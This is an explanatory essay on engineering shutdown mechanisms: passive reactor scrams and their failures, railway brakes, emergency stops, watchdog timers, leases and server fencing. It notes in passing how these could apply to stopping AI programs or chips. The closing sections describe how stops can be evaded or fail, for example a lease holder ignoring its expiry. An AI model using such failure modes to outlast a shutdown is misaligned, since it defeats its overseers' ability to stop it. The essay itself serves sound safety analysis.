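The next case may come from SR-1 Freedom, a reactor-powered spacecraft. NASA (2026) plans to launch it in 2028 and announced in November 2026 that the project had passed a major review and that the key elements of the spacecraft were settled. NASA's illustrations show it at Mars. A reactor there could not fall to Earth, but a radio command would take about 3 to 22 minutes to reach it, so any urgent shutdown would have to start on board. SR-1 is also meant to demonstrate nuclear electric propulsion, in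 which a reactor powers electric thrusters. In 1965, interference from an electric thruster persuaded SNAP-10A's operators to leave the automatic shutdown off.

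## What makes a shutdown passive, and how well has it worked?

By the late 1980s, reactor designers were calling many new designs "passive" or "inherently safe" without agreeing on what the words meant. In 1988, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gathered engineers in Västerås, Sweden, to define the terms. *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (IAEA, 1991) came out of that work. As a sanity test, no definition was supposed to let anyone call Three Mile Island or Chernobyl inherently safe based on what engineers knew before the accidents there.

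### Four degrees of passivity

A safety system needs something to start the change from normal running to a safe state, a force to carry it out and a way of staying in the safe state. The IAEA calls a system passive if it has all three within itself, and active otherwise.

The drafters had first considered a simpler rule, that a passive device has no moving parts, but it led to awkward exceptions. A rupture disc, a thin plate that bursts at a set pressure, moves when it works, yet everyone agreed it was passive. Check valves, which let fluid flow in only one direction, caused more argument because some engineers thought they were unreliable. The group eventually based its definition on how a device operates, regardless of its failure rate. It then divided passive systems into four categories, with category A the most self-contained.

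| Category | What the IAEA allows | One of its examples | Nearest equivalent on SNAP-10A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No signal, outside power, moving parts or moving fluid; thermal expansion doesn't count as movement | The metal cladding around nuclear fuel | The core's loss of reactivity as it heats, which regulates the reactor but doesn't stop it |
| B | Moving fluid | Borated water that flows in when a pressure balance fails | None |
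| C | Moving parts | A spring-loaded relief valve | The temperature device; melting of the band on re-entry |
| D | An automatic signal that starts a passive process, using stored energy only | Control rods that fall by gravity | The low-voltage trip |

These categories came 26 years after SNAP-10A flew, so placing it in them is a matter of judgement. The temperature device is the easiest to place. A cooling pipe broke its stud and springs then completed the shutdown, and the IAEA lists temperature-driven trip mechanisms under category C. Melting on re-entry fits the same category more loosely, because the heat comes from outside the satellite, although nobody has to supply it.

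The low-voltage trip belongs in Category D, which the IAEA sums up as "passive execution/active initiation". Sensors and timers started the shutdown, and springs completed it. A Category D system can't rely on continuously generated power, so the trip qualifies only if the heater ran on the Agena's batteries rather than the reactor's output. The circuit switched to those batteries before it fired, which suggests that the trip qualifies.

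The ground command used the same heater, band and springs, but it fits none of the four categories because the 1991 document excludes manual initiation. The IAEA's *Terms for Describing Advanced Nuclear Power Plants*, published in 2023, still treats the 1991 categories as the most common reference, but it defines a passive system as one that either people or automatic equipment may start. The ground command might qualify under that definition. The older rule is more useful for judging SNAP-10A, because even good springs could not shut down the reactor without a command.

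The IAEA also calls a design "fail-safe" only if the failure in question leads directly to a safe condition, without activating another system. SNAP-10A's low-voltage trip needed power to complete the shutdown, so it was passive in the weakest sense but not fail-safe against a loss of power.

A device in a higher category is not necessarily more reliable. The IAEA warns that passive equipment can still break, corrode or slowly deform, and that people can deliberately interfere with it. It uses "foolproof" to mean protected only against the mistakes of people who mean well. Its list has no term for a machine that works against its own shutdown, because reactors don't do that.

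### A fuel that would poison itself

None of SNAP-10A's release paths could stop a healthy reactor in orbit unless somebody ordered it. Engineers on the SNAP safety programme studied a way to make shutdown happen without an order. Harty (1983) reviewed their work for the designers of a later space reactor in *SP-100 Program Space Reactor System and Subsystem Investigations*, and explained that they did this because shutdown was "not a natural consequence of reactor operation or space environments".

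SNAP fuel was an alloy of uranium and zirconium that held a large amount of hydrogen. The proposal was to add tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen with a half-life of 12.26 years. Tritium decays into helium-3, which absorbs neutrons strongly. As helium-3 built up in the fuel, it would absorb more and more neutrons until the chain reaction could no longer sustain itself.

The fraction of the tritium that has decayed after t years is 1 − 2^(−t/12.26), or about 5.5 percent after the planned one-year mission, 25 percent after five years, 43 percent after ten and 94 percent after fifty. A helium-3 nucleus that absorbs a neutron turns back into tritium, so running the reactor would not use up the poison the way it uses up most neutron absorbers.

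The reactor would have shut down gradually. Because the core gained reactivity as it cooled, the first helium-3 poison would only have made it run slightly cooler. The core would not have gone cold until the poison removed more reactivity than the roughly 2.25 dollars that heat and power removed at full output.

Harty reports that in a long enough orbit, the slow poisoning would reduce the hazard of re-entry almost as well as a prompt shutdown after one year, and in orbits of more than 400 years it would essentially remove the hazard. Harty also reports laboratory tests in which the fuel lost less than 5 percent of its helium-3 in five years at operating temperature. Tritium spread evenly through the fuel within 72 hours at 1,300°F (700°C), and little of it escaped through the cladding. The engineers also showed that they could load the tritium into the fuel. All of these measurements came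 from fuel that had never been inside a running reactor.

This would have been a category A shutdown, with no signal, no power and no parts that could jam. Its weakness was that nobody could have changed its timing, either to stop the reactor in an emergency in the first month or to keep it running another year for a crew that depended on it. SNAP-10A seems to have flown without it. The design summary by Atomics International lists everything expected to change the core's reactivity, and the list does not include tritium or helium-3.

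### Rods that fall when the current stops

The best-tested passive shutdown is much simpler. In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common kind of power reactor, electromagnetic latches hold the control rods above the core. When the current stops, the latches open and the rods fall. The rods take over two seconds to fall the 3.7 metres of a typical core, compared with about 0.9 seconds in free fall, because the water slows them.

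This is the IAEA's standard example of category D, and it is also fail-safe against a loss of power. A scram order cuts the current, so a broken cable or a blackout has the same effect. However, a brief electrical fault can also shut down a healthy power station.

In boiling-water reactors, the rods enter from below and have to be pushed upward. Each rod has a tank of pressurized water, and a loss of current opens valves that let the pressure drive the rod in. On 11 March 2011, a huge earthquake set off automatic scrams in all 11 reactors then running in north-eastern Japan. All of them were boiling-water reactors, and the chain reaction stopped in each one.

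Power reactors around the world have scrammed many thousands of times, and serious failures have been rare. In two failures in the United States in the early 1980s, the fail-safe principle worked as intended, but the control rods still did not go in.

On 28 June 1980, operators at Browns Ferry 3, a boiling-water reactor in Alabama, ordered a scram from about 36 percent power as part of a planned shutdown. Of the reactor's 185 control rods, 76 failed to go all the way in, nearly all of them on one side of the core. After a second attempt, 59 rods were still partly out, and after a third, 47 were. The fourth scram drove in the rest, about 15 minutes after the first.

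The signal had arrived and the valves had opened, but the water leaving the rod drives had too little room to drain. As a drive moves, it pushes water out from the other side of its piston. Although each rod had its own drive and pressure tank, all the drives on one side of the core emptied into the same set of pipes. Those pipes should have been empty, but they had drained badly and were already largely full. The instruments meant to warn of this measured the level in a separate tank, which was not full.

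Salem 1, a pressurised-water reactor in New Jersey, had two circuit breakers in series between the power supply and the rods, so opening either one would drop the rods. On 25 February 1983, the automatic system correctly signalled a scram, but neither breaker opened. An operator stopped the reactor by hand about half a minute later. Investigators later found in the plant's records that both breakers had also failed to open on an automatic signal three days earlier. Nobody had noticed because an operator had ordered a manual scram at almost the same moment.

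Each breaker had a coil that held back a spring-driven latch for as long as the coil had voltage. The automatic system removed the voltage, as a fail-safe, de-energise-to-trip design requires, but the latches stuck because of wear and poor lubrication. The operator's switch worked because it also sent current to a second, energise-to-trip coil, which forced the breaker open. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) afterwards had plants of this type connect the automatic signal to both coils, so that the breakers would still open if either the power failed or the latch stuck.

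### Why a second device helps less than it should

Salem's two breakers would provide very good protection if their failures were independent. Two breakers that each fail 0.2 percent of the time would then fail together only 4 times in a million. The same reasoning applies to SNAP-10A's two release devices.

Now suppose that a tenth of each device's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a bad batch of grease. Engineers call this share the beta factor, β. If p is the failure rate of one device, the chance of losing both is roughly

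βp + [(1 − β)p]²

The first term is 0.1 × 0.002, or 200 in a million, and the second is about 3 in a million. The pair therefore fails about 203 times in a million, roughly 50 times as often as simple multiplication would give.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two devices fail together | Three devices fail together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 in a million | 8 in a billion |
| 1 percent | 24 in a million | 20 in a million |
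| 10 percent | 203 in a million | 200 in a million |

The last column assumes that the shared cause disables all three devices. With a beta factor of 10 percent, adding a third device of the same kind barely improves the result, and even ten devices would do little better than two. Reducing the share of failures that have a common cause from 10 percent to 1 percent improves the result more than eightfold without adding any hardware.

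Even a 1 percent share is hard to demonstrate, because a device that fails twice in a thousand demands would need 50,000 demands to produce a hundred failures, only one of which would have the shared cause. Designers therefore mostly have to look for shared causes by reasoning, and these causes can be as ordinary as the drain at Browns Ferry. Independent faults could not plausibly have stopped 76 rods at once there. Even if each rod had a 1 percent chance of sticking, a reactor with 185 rods would usually have only one or two stuck.

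The usual remedy is to add a different kind of device. In 1984, the NRC began requiring backup equipment that differed from the ordinary trip system, so that one fault was less likely to disable both. SNAP-10A's designers had already used two different release devices, but this approach doesn't protect against a fault in a shared part, and both devices relied on the same band.

### The rods at Chernobyl

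A common cause can stop a safeguard from acting, but a safeguard can also act and make the problem worse. At Chernobyl, the emergency shutdown increased reactivity for the first few seconds.

The plant's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet type that used graphite to slow neutrons and water to carry away heat. The water affected the chain reaction mainly by absorbing neutrons. The control rods moved in water-filled channels, and each had an absorbing section of boron carbide with a graphite section about 4.5 metres long hanging below it. When a rod was up, its graphite kept water out of the channel, so the absorber had a greater effect when it was lowered than if it had replaced water.

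The core was seven metres high, so when the rod was fully raised, there was more than a metre of water beneath the graphite. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed out that water, so the bottom of the core lost an absorber before the boron carbide had gone far into the top. This made little difference if only a few rods moved, but on 26 April 1986 the operators had raised nearly all of them.

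When the operators at Chernobyl pressed the scram button, the control rods needed about 18 seconds to insert fully, but the power surged within a few seconds and destroyed the reactor. Boiling was the larger cause. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so an RBMK gained reactivity as its coolant boiled. Analysts have differed over how much the rods contributed, though most accept that they helped to start the surge. Engineers had measured the rods' effect on reactivity at another RBMK, in Lithuania, in 1983. After the accident, designers altered the rods to reduce the column of water below them and made the scram much faster.

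SNAP-10A's reflector had no such reversal. Most of its effect came in the first few degrees of movement, so the reactor would have become much less reactive even if one half of the reflector had jammed after swinging a little way. A designer can check for this property separately from reliability by asking what happens if a stop is only partly completed.

### Reactors that settled down by themselves

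Twenty-three days before the Chernobyl accident, engineers in Idaho switched off the pumps of Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) while it was at full power with its scram system disabled. Argonne National Laboratory had run the reactor since 1964. It was rated at 62.5 megawatts of heat, and its core sat in a pool of about 340 cubic metres of liquid sodium.

Sumner and Wei (2012), in *Benchmark Specifications and Data Requirements for EBR-II Shutdown Heat Removal Tests*, describe a test on 3 April 1986 in which operators cut power to both main coolant pumps and to the pump in the next cooling loop. The flow of sodium coolant fell as the spinning machinery that fed the pumps ran down, so the core heated quickly. The fuel and the steel around it expanded, the fuel assemblies bent, and the long shafts that held the control rods lengthened. These small movements lowered the reactivity, partly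 by letting more neutrons escape, and fission stopped. Temperatures peaked at what Sumner and Wei call a "high, but acceptable" level and then fell.

This was an inherent shutdown, as the term is used here, because no device had to act. Like SNAP-10A's shutdown in orbit, it relied on neutron leakage, but the leakage increased because the core expanded rather than because a reflector was missing. The Argonne engineers ran a second test from full power the same day, also without a scram. They stopped removing heat from the reactor, and the power again fell without damage.

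*EBR-II Passive Safety Demonstration Tests Benchmark Analyses* (2017) ranks the pump test as the most severe loss of flow without a scram in a series of about 50 tests. The result is impressive but specific to the reactor's design. EBR-II was small and had metal fuel, which Sumner and Wei credit with much of the favourable response. They also point out that the same kinds of feedback can make an accident worse in a different reactor. The plant also had some powered help, since the test data include the flow from a small battery-powered auxiliary pump. This kind of shutdown lasts only while the core stays hot. As the core cools, it regains reactivity, so the operators still need rods to keep it shut down when cold.

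The same physics was at work in KRUSTY, a prototype space reactor much closer to SNAP-10A. It produced up to about five kilowatts of heat, and its operators controlled it by raising and lowering a beryllium oxide reflector on a lift table. *Results of the KRUSTY Nuclear System Test* (Poston, Gibson and colleagues, 2020) describes a 28-hour run in Nevada that began on 20 March 2018.

The operators started the reactor by raising the reflector until the core had 15 cents of excess reactivity. The power began at tens of millionths of a watt, grew by a factor of 2.7 about every 50 seconds, and reached 3.7 kilowatts about 15 minutes later. By then the fuel was hot enough to expand, which lowered its reactivity, and the power began to fall without anyone touching the controls. For the rest of the run, the reactor's heat output rose and fell with the amount of heat its engines drew. In the final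 tests, the operators removed the active cooling. Poston and colleagues conclude that KRUSTY could tolerate any credible worst case without active control.

Over several hours the fuel became about 35°C hotter than planned. A steel vessel between the fuel and the reflector had warmed and lengthened, which lowered the fuel further into the reflector. The beryllium oxide reflector had also warmed, which made it return slightly more neutrons to this core. Poston and colleagues put each effect at 3 or 4 cents of reactivity. Since each degree of heating in the fuel removed 0.2 cents, the fuel had to warm by about 35 degrees to cancel the 7 cents the two effects had added. The models had predicted some drift but much less, partly because they left out the movement of warm air, and the reflector heated four times as fast as forecast. The operators brought the temperature back by lowering the reflector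 three times, by about 0.6 millimetres in all.

The drift did no harm, and Poston and colleagues attribute it mainly to the ground-test equipment. It is still a useful warning about inherent safety, because every part near the core contributed to the feedback, including parts the designers had put there for other reasons.

KRUSTY also succeeded mainly at regulating its own power. A reactor that adjusts itself to demand, like SNAP-10A, can keep running at very low power when demand nearly vanishes. Somebody had to lower the reflector to end KRUSTY's chain reaction for good.

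### Stopping by breaking

Thermal feedback also has a limit, which engineers in the SNAP programme found by deliberately exceeding it. In the SNAPTRAN tests in Idaho, they suddenly added large amounts of reactivity to SNAP-10A-type reactors to learn what a launch-pad accident might do.

The first reactor survived. The engineers spun its control drums through their most reactive position and out again, which added as much as 4.15 dollars of reactivity for a few hundredths of a second. For SNAPTRAN-2, on 11 January 1966, they modified the drums to turn inward and stay there. According to Harty, this added 5.05 dollars. The reactor released about 47 megajoules, as much heat as SNAP-10A produced in 20 minutes of normal operation. It blew apart, and some of the fuel melted.

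The core had lost reactivity as it heated, as intended. The measured rate was about 0.21 cents per degree Fahrenheit. At that rate, the fuel would have had to warm by about 2,400°F (1,350°C) to cancel 5.05 dollars of reactivity, and the reactor broke apart instead. Its scattered pieces could not sustain a chain reaction, so the destruction itself shut the reactor down without a signal, outside power or an operator.

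An earlier test, SNAPTRAN-3, shows the mechanism more clearly. On 1 April 1964, it imitated a reactor falling into water. The engineers submerged a core surrounded by a neutron-absorbing sleeve, then used an explosive charge to pull the sleeve away at about 27 metres per second. This added 3.60 dollars of reactivity, well above the 1.30 dollars that Atomics International estimated for the flight core in deep water. High-speed film showed the vessel bulging outward. Each tenth of an inch of expansion reduced reactivity by at least 66 cents, and hydrogen boiling out of the hot fuel then broke the core apart.

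Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*, a history of the site's reactors, presents the reactor's immediate self-destruction as a fairly good outcome, because it happened before a large stock of radioactive fission products could build up. If the submerged reactor had kept running, it would have been more dangerous to approach and would have had more to release. This reasoning holds for a small, fresh core at a remote site. At Chernobyl, the destruction of the core also ended the chain reaction, but it released fission products from more than two years of operation.

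### The heat that remains

Radioactive fission fragments keep producing heat even after a perfect scram, and operators cannot turn it off. By Poston and colleagues' rough figures, this decay heat builds up to about 3 percent of the fission power after one minute of steady running, 5 percent after half an hour and 6 percent after a day.

It then fades slowly. A standard formula, the Way–Wigner approximation, gives decay heat as a fraction of the earlier power:

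P/P₀ ≈ 0.062 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here T is the time the reactor ran and t is the time since it stopped, both in seconds. After a year of running, the fraction is about 6 percent one second after shutdown, 1 percent after an hour and 0.4 percent after a day. SNAP-10A, a 39.5-kilowatt reactor, would have produced about 2.4 kilowatts, 400 watts and 170 watts at those times. A power station reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat would still be making about 30 megawatts after an hour and 13 after a day.

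Decay heat caused the disaster at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. The three reactors running there were among the 11 that scrammed successfully in the earthquake. Less than an hour later, a tsunami knocked out most of the electricity for their cooling systems, and over the next few days the heat melted all three cores. The shutdown had worked, but the reactors also needed cooling to reach a safe state.

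Designers can make the cooling passive too. On 20 June 1984, the EBR-II team scrammed the reactor from full power, cut off all its pumps and left it alone. Hot sodium rose out of the core and cooler sodium replaced it, and this natural circulation removed the decay heat. In IAEA terms that is category B, since only a fluid moved. Sumner and Wei note that the team had limited the run at full power to less than two hours to keep the decay heat low. By the Way–Wigner formula, a two-hour run leaves less than half as much decay heat ten minutes after shutdown as a year-long run does, so the test was less severe than an accident late in a long run would have been.

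A core makes heat throughout its volume and loses it through its surface. Small reactors shed decay heat more easily because they have more surface relative to their volume, which is also why they leak a larger share of their neutrons. SNAP-10A's radiator could shed nearly 40 kilowatts into space, so 2.4 kilowatts of decay heat posed little threat to the reactor.

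## Which machines and computers can be stopped without their cooperation?

Trains, factory machines and computers have long had stops that take away something the machine needs to keep running. A train's brakes come on when its air pipe loses pressure, and a server restarts when its software stops sending a regular signal. Engineers have used these stops far more than SNAP-10A's reflector release, so they know much more about how such stops fail.

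### Air brakes

George Westinghouse patented an air brake for trains in 1869. When the driver opened a valve, compressed air from the locomotive ran down a pipe to a cylinder under each carriage and pressed the brake shoes against the wheels. It was an energise-to-trip stop that used air instead of current. If the train broke in two, so did the pipe, and the rear half had no brakes.

A few years later, Westinghouse reversed the arrangement, and trains still use the result. The pipe stays full of compressed air while the train runs. Each carriage has its own air tank and a valve that compares the pressure in the tank with the pressure in the pipe. In its classic form, the brake works like this:

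1. While the pipe is at full pressure, the valve fills the tank from the pipe and leaves the brake cylinder open to the outside air, so the brakes are off.
2. When the pressure in the pipe falls, the higher pressure in the tank pushes the valve across.
3. The valve closes the cylinder's outlet and lets air from the tank into the cylinder, which puts the brakes on.
4. To release the brakes, the driver pumps the pipe back up to full pressure.

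A drop in pressure applies the brakes whether the driver braked, a passenger pulled the emergency handle or a hose burst. The force comes from air already on the carriage. The pressure drop travels a little slower than sound, so the last wagon of a two-kilometre freight train starts braking about seven seconds after the first.

The brake depends on every tank being full and the pipe being open along the whole train, and neither is certain. On 27 June 1988, a passenger on a commuter train bound for the Gare de Lyon in Paris pulled the emergency handle to get off at a station. While resetting the brakes, the driver accidentally closed a valve in the pipe and lost control of the brakes on most of the train. The brakes behind the valve stayed on, so the crew released them by draining their air. The train then ran into the terminus with very little braking and hit another train, killing 56 people.

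A spurious trip on a railway usually causes only a delay and a few worn wheels. In Paris, the danger came from the restart, when the crew disabled a safeguard they thought had jammed.

Some trains still have an older kind of brake that needs air pressure to hold. In July 2013, a parked oil train in Quebec was relying partly on brakes of this kind in its locomotives. After a fire, firefighters shut down the engine supplying the air. The pressure leaked away over about an hour, and the train rolled downhill into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where 47 people died.

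### The dead man's handle

If a train driver collapses while the brake pipe is at full pressure, the air brake won't stop the train on its own, but a dead man's handle will. The driver holds a handle or pedal against a spring. If the driver lets go, the spring pushes it back, which cuts power to the motors and lets the air out of the brake pipe.

The device works only if a driver who becomes unable to drive also releases the handle. On 31 January 2003, a driver near Waterfall, in New South Wales, had a heart attack at the controls. The train had a pedal that the driver had to keep partly pressed, and the weight of the unconscious driver's legs held it in position. The train derailed on a curve, killing seven people, including the driver, and injuring 40.

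Many railways require the driver to do something regularly to keep the train running. With the German system, Sifa, the driver holds down a pedal and must briefly release it at least every 30 seconds. If the driver doesn't, a lamp lights, a buzzer sounds 2.5 seconds later, and the brakes come on 2.5 seconds after that. Each release acts as an expiring authorisation with a very short term. In the worst case, the driver collapses just after renewing it with a foot still on the pedal, and a train at 160 kilometres an hour travels about 1.5 kilometres before it starts to brake. A shorter interval would reduce that distance but distract drivers more and cause more unnecessary stops.

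### Emergency stops in factories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three numbered categories, which are unrelated to the IAEA's lettered categories of passive systems.

| Stop category | What happens | Allowed as an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | Yes |
| 1 | The controller brings the machine to a halt, then the power goes off | Yes |
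| 2 | The controller brings the machine to a halt, and the power stays on | No |

A category 0 stop works even if the machine's controller has crashed. In the usual de-energise-to-trip circuit, a current holds the main switch closed. Pressing the emergency button interrupts that current and the switch opens. The machine then stays off until somebody starts it again.

Cutting the power immediately is safe only if the machine is safe without it. A large saw blade may keep spinning for a minute or more, and an electromagnet on a crane drops its load. A category 1 stop can use the motor to brake the blade or give the crane time to lower the load, but it needs a working controller. Designers often add a separate timer that gives the controller a fixed time to stop the machine gently, then cuts the power whether or not the machine has halted.

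A false alarm may ruin the piece in the machine or jam a production line. Manufacturers accept this fairly easily because the damage usually stays on site and workers can restart the line.

### Emergency power-off

Some computer rooms have a similar button. UC San Diego's *Emergency Power Off* describes a server room with a covered button at each exit door, any of which cuts every electrical circuit in the room. Large data centres have batteries and generators to keep the computers running when the mains fails, so the button has to disconnect those too. Many of these systems are energise-to-trip, meaning they need a control current to shut off the power, so a broken control wire disables the button instead of causing an accidental shutdown.

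An emergency power off button does not depend on the software, but it gives programs no time to save their work. TechTarget's *What is an emergency power off (EPO) button?* warns that this can prolong an outage. It also reports that accidental presses have historically been a major cause of data-centre outages, usually because somebody mistook the button for a door release. A button beside the exit is easy to reach in a fire, but people also expect a door release there.

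Somebody pressed such a button on 29 August 2021 at the New York subway's Rail Control Center, whose computers staff need to run the trains. Mass Transit's *MTA’s Aug. 29 power outage attributed to human error* gives the sequence of events from two engineering firms' reports. At 8:25 p.m., a dip in the mains supply knocked out some mechanical equipment. According to The Columbian, the dip lasted only milliseconds, and staff were getting the equipment working again when somebody pushed the button. At 9:06 p.m., everything connected to one of the building's power distribution units lost power.

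Staff didn't reset the breakers until 10:30, and the last systems came back at 11:15, more than two hours after someone pressed the button. The engineers blamed the delay on poorly organised maintenance and a lack of equipment for monitoring the power supply. Newsday reports that the outage stranded more than 600 riders on 80 trains, about half of the trains running at the time. Many riders walked out onto the tracks, so emergency workers had to search the tunnels before the trains could move again. The button was probably pressed by accident, since its plastic guard was missing.

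A cover on a power-off button does little to stop someone who means to press it. On the night of 15 April 2007, a contract worker entered a data centre at the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's electricity grid. SecurityInfoWatch's *FBI Arrests One in Power-Grid Sabotage*, citing the FBI's affidavit, reports that the worker got in with a valid security clearance, broke the button's glass cover with a hammer and cut power to most of the data centre. The agency lost contact with the electricity market for about two hours, according to UPI's *Man attempted to shut down power grid* (2007). California ISO (2007) said that the grid kept operating normally. The market computers were apparently separate enough from grid control that losing them did not cause a blackout.

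Another safeguard can also trigger an unneeded stop. Darrow (2017) reports in *How a Fire Alarm Caused a Glitch for Microsoft’s Azure Cloud* that a fire-suppression system at a European data centre accidentally released its gas during maintenance. The air handling units shut down automatically, as they would in a real fire. Without cooling, parts of the building overheated, some equipment shut itself down, and customers lost some services for seven hours.

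### Watchdog timers

Most computer faults don't justify cutting power to a whole room. A watchdog timer restarts a single computer. It is a counter, usually in separate hardware, that runs down towards zero. Working software resets it every few seconds, which engineers call feeding the watchdog. If the software freezes, the counter reaches zero and the hardware forces a restart.

The separate hardware is important because a watchdog made only of software cannot restart a machine whose processors are all stuck. *Configuring Disk-Based SBD in an Existing High Availability Cluster* (2026), a guide from the Linux software company SUSE, also describes this software version, which needs at least one working processor. SUSE recommends it only for testing.

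A watchdog works only if a fault stops the program from feeding it. It catches crashes and frozen programs well, but a program that keeps feeding it on time can do any amount of damage without causing a restart. The watchdog also stops the computer only for the length of a restart, so it suits faults that a restart clears.

The harm from an unnecessary restart depends on what the computer was doing. In July 1997, a scheduling fault on the Mars Pathfinder lander delayed one urgent task, and the watchdog repeatedly restarted a computer that was mostly working. Each restart postponed the rest of that day's observations. Engineers on Earth found the fault and sent a correction.

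### Leases

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) describes how to take back a right from a computer that nobody can reach. A lease gives its holder certain rights for a limited time. If the holder doesn't renew it, the rights end without anyone having to send a message.

Leases were designed for computers that keep copies of files from a central server. In one example, a workstation fetches a program with a ten-second lease. During that time, it can reuse its copy without checking the server for changes. Anyone who wants to change the program must wait until every leaseholder approves the change or its lease runs out. A workstation that crashes or loses its network connection can therefore delay the change by at most ten seconds.

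Shorter leases return control sooner but need more renewals. In Gray and Cheriton's model, a computer that reads files R times a second under a lease of t seconds sends 1/(1 + Rt) as many requests as it would if it checked on every read. They measured R at 0.864, so a ten-second lease cuts requests to about 10 percent. Much longer leases would save little more. Some proposals would give AI chips an expiring authorisation of this kind, with the same trade-off between stopping quickly and renewing less often.

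A lease also depends on clocks. Gray and Cheriton point out that if the grantor's clock runs fast or the holder's runs slow, the grantor may reassign the resource while the holder is still using it. The opposite errors only waste time.

Suppose a lease lasts 60 seconds and either clock may run up to 1 percent fast or slow. A holder whose clock is 1 percent slow counts 60 seconds in 60/0.99, or 60.6, real seconds. In that time, a grantor's clock that is 1 percent fast counts 60.6 × 1.01, or about 61.2, seconds, so the grantor must wait that long by its own clock. The table shows the results in real seconds.

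| Holder's clock | Grantor's clock | Holder stops at | Reassignment after a 60-second wait | Reassignment after a 61.2-second wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% slow | 1% fast | 60.6 | 59.4 (too early) | 60.6 |
| Exact | Exact | 60.0 | 60.0 | 61.2 |
| 1% fast | 1% slow | 59.4 | 60.6 | 61.8 |

The extra wait prevents overlap, but in the last case it leaves the resource idle for 2.4 seconds. The example also assumes that the holder starts counting when it requests the lease rather than when the reply arrives, so a slow reply shortens the holder's time instead of extending it past the grantor's.

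The method needs a known limit on how fast the clocks can drift apart. In an analysis of the Redlock locking scheme, Kleppmann (2016) notes that some system clocks jump by minutes when an administrator or a time service corrects them. An allowance of 1.2 seconds would not cover a jump that large.

A lease that expires by mistake does little harm if the holder can renew it at once. But if the grantor has failed, every holder has to stop when its lease runs out, including those working properly.

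### When the holder carries on

A holder can still act after its lease expires, although it no longer has the right to. Gray and Cheriton's guarantee excludes certain Byzantine failures, in which a part behaves arbitrarily instead of stopping. The guarantee would not cover a holder that ignored the expiry.

Even a program designed to comply with its lease can overrun it. Kleppmann describes a program that checks its lease, finds it valid and then freezes while the computer clears unused memory. These freezes are usually short, but some have lasted several minutes. Suppose the program checks a 60-second lease at 59 seconds and freezes for three minutes. By the time it resumes and changes the file, another program has been using that file for nearly three minutes. HBase, a widely used database, once had this fault. Checking again just before the change doesn't solve the problem, because the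 program can still freeze between the check and the change. The network can also delay a message sent during the lease until after the lease has expired.

Kleppmann's remedy is to have the storage system check every request. Each new lease comes with a higher number, called a fencing token. In his example, the first holder gets 33 and freezes, and the second gets 34 and writes to the file. When the first holder resumes and sends its change with the number 33, the storage system refuses the change because it has already accepted a 34. The notes of etcd, an open-source program that many systems use to coordinate their computers, recommend the same method.

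The resource, rather than the holder, now enforces the lease, so enforcement works even if the holder hasn't detected that its lease has ended. But every route to the resource must include the check, and the check can't undo anything the old holder did elsewhere. The tokens are only a counter, which is enough to catch a program that acts after its lease has ended by accident, but Kleppmann doesn't offer them as protection against a malicious program.

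### Cutting off a suspect server

Server clusters, groups of computers that take over each other's work, often use fencing. Red Hat's *Fencing*, part of a guide to cluster software, defines fencing as the ability to make a computer unable to run its services even when it doesn't respond to commands. Power fencing switches the computer off. Fabric fencing leaves it running but blocks its access to the network or to shared storage. Engineers also call fencing STONITH, for "shoot the other node in the head", where a node is one computer in the cluster.

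Clusters need fencing because a server that stops replying may still be working, for example when only the network between it and another server has failed. If both servers then take control of the same database, they can corrupt it, so the cluster cuts off one before the other takes over. Fencing stops a computer so that its work can safely continue on another, whereas someone trying to stop an AI program that can run on many machines would want its work to stop on all of them.

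Red Hat's rules for fencing devices assume very little about the target:

- The device must not need the target to work properly. Logging in and asking the computer to shut down is acceptable only as a test.
- It must not depend on the network that the cluster itself uses.
- At least one device must have a power supply separate from the target's.

Red Hat's *Configure Fencing* illustrates the last two rules with the management controller built into many servers, which can switch the server off by remote command. If the controller shares the server's power or network, one failure can disable both. The other servers then can't confirm that the server has stopped, so the cluster has to stop all its services.

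Red Hat's current instructions also require a hard power cut rather than an orderly shutdown. If a server has two power supplies, both must be off before either comes back on, or the server may never lose power. The cluster does nothing else during fencing. An administrator can manually confirm that a server is off, but confirming this by mistake can corrupt the data. Power fencing is an energise-to-trip stop, but the cluster compensates because it does not continue until it has confirmation that the stop worked.

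Clusters without a remote power switch can combine fencing with a watchdog timer. In the system SUSE describes, servers leave messages for each other on a shared disk. A program on each server reads these messages and restarts the server if it finds an order to do so. It also restarts the server if it loses contact with the disk, since no order could then arrive. If the program freezes, it stops resetting the watchdog timer, and the hardware restarts the server.

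The other servers then have to wait, as the grantor of a lease does. ClusterLabs, the project behind this cluster software, says the wait must be longer than the watchdog's timeout, and Red Hat recommends twice the timeout when a cluster relies on the watchdog alone. Doubling a 60-second timeout adds a 60-second margin, compared with the 1.2 seconds that clock drift alone required in the lease example. This method is safer than an ordinary lease because hardware enforces the expiry. But it still relies on the program that feeds the watchdog, which runs on the suspect server, so it requires more assumptions about the target than an outside power switch does.

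Slow storage can cause a server to shut down needlessly. The manual for Debian, another version of Linux, says that a server must be able to read most of its message disks within the timeout, so a server with three disks can lose one without restarting. Dell's *How to implement SBD STONITH in Linux clusters* warns that a healthy server may shut itself down if its storage takes too long to switch to a spare connection. In one of Dell's examples, the storage may take 30 seconds to give up on a lost connection, so the watchdog timeout is 36 seconds and the other servers wait 72 seconds. Longer timeouts prevent needless shutdowns but prolong real outages.

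### When servers shut each other down

GitHub's *Downtime last Saturday* (2012) shows how much disruption spurious fencing can cause. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, kept its files on pairs of servers, one active and the other holding a copy. If the second server lost contact with the active one, it would cut the active server's power and take over.

On 22 December 2012, engineers investigating a problem with a network switch stopped a program on it, as they had often done before. This time, the network between many of the servers froze for about 90 seconds. The file servers were still working, but many pairs lost contact for longer than their timeouts allowed. The backup servers sent commands to cut their partners' power, and the frozen network failed to deliver some of those commands.

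When the network recovered, both servers in some pairs were set to be active, and they shut each other down. Engineers then had to work out which server in each pair held the newest data before restarting it. This took more than five hours, and GitHub kept the whole site offline until they finished.

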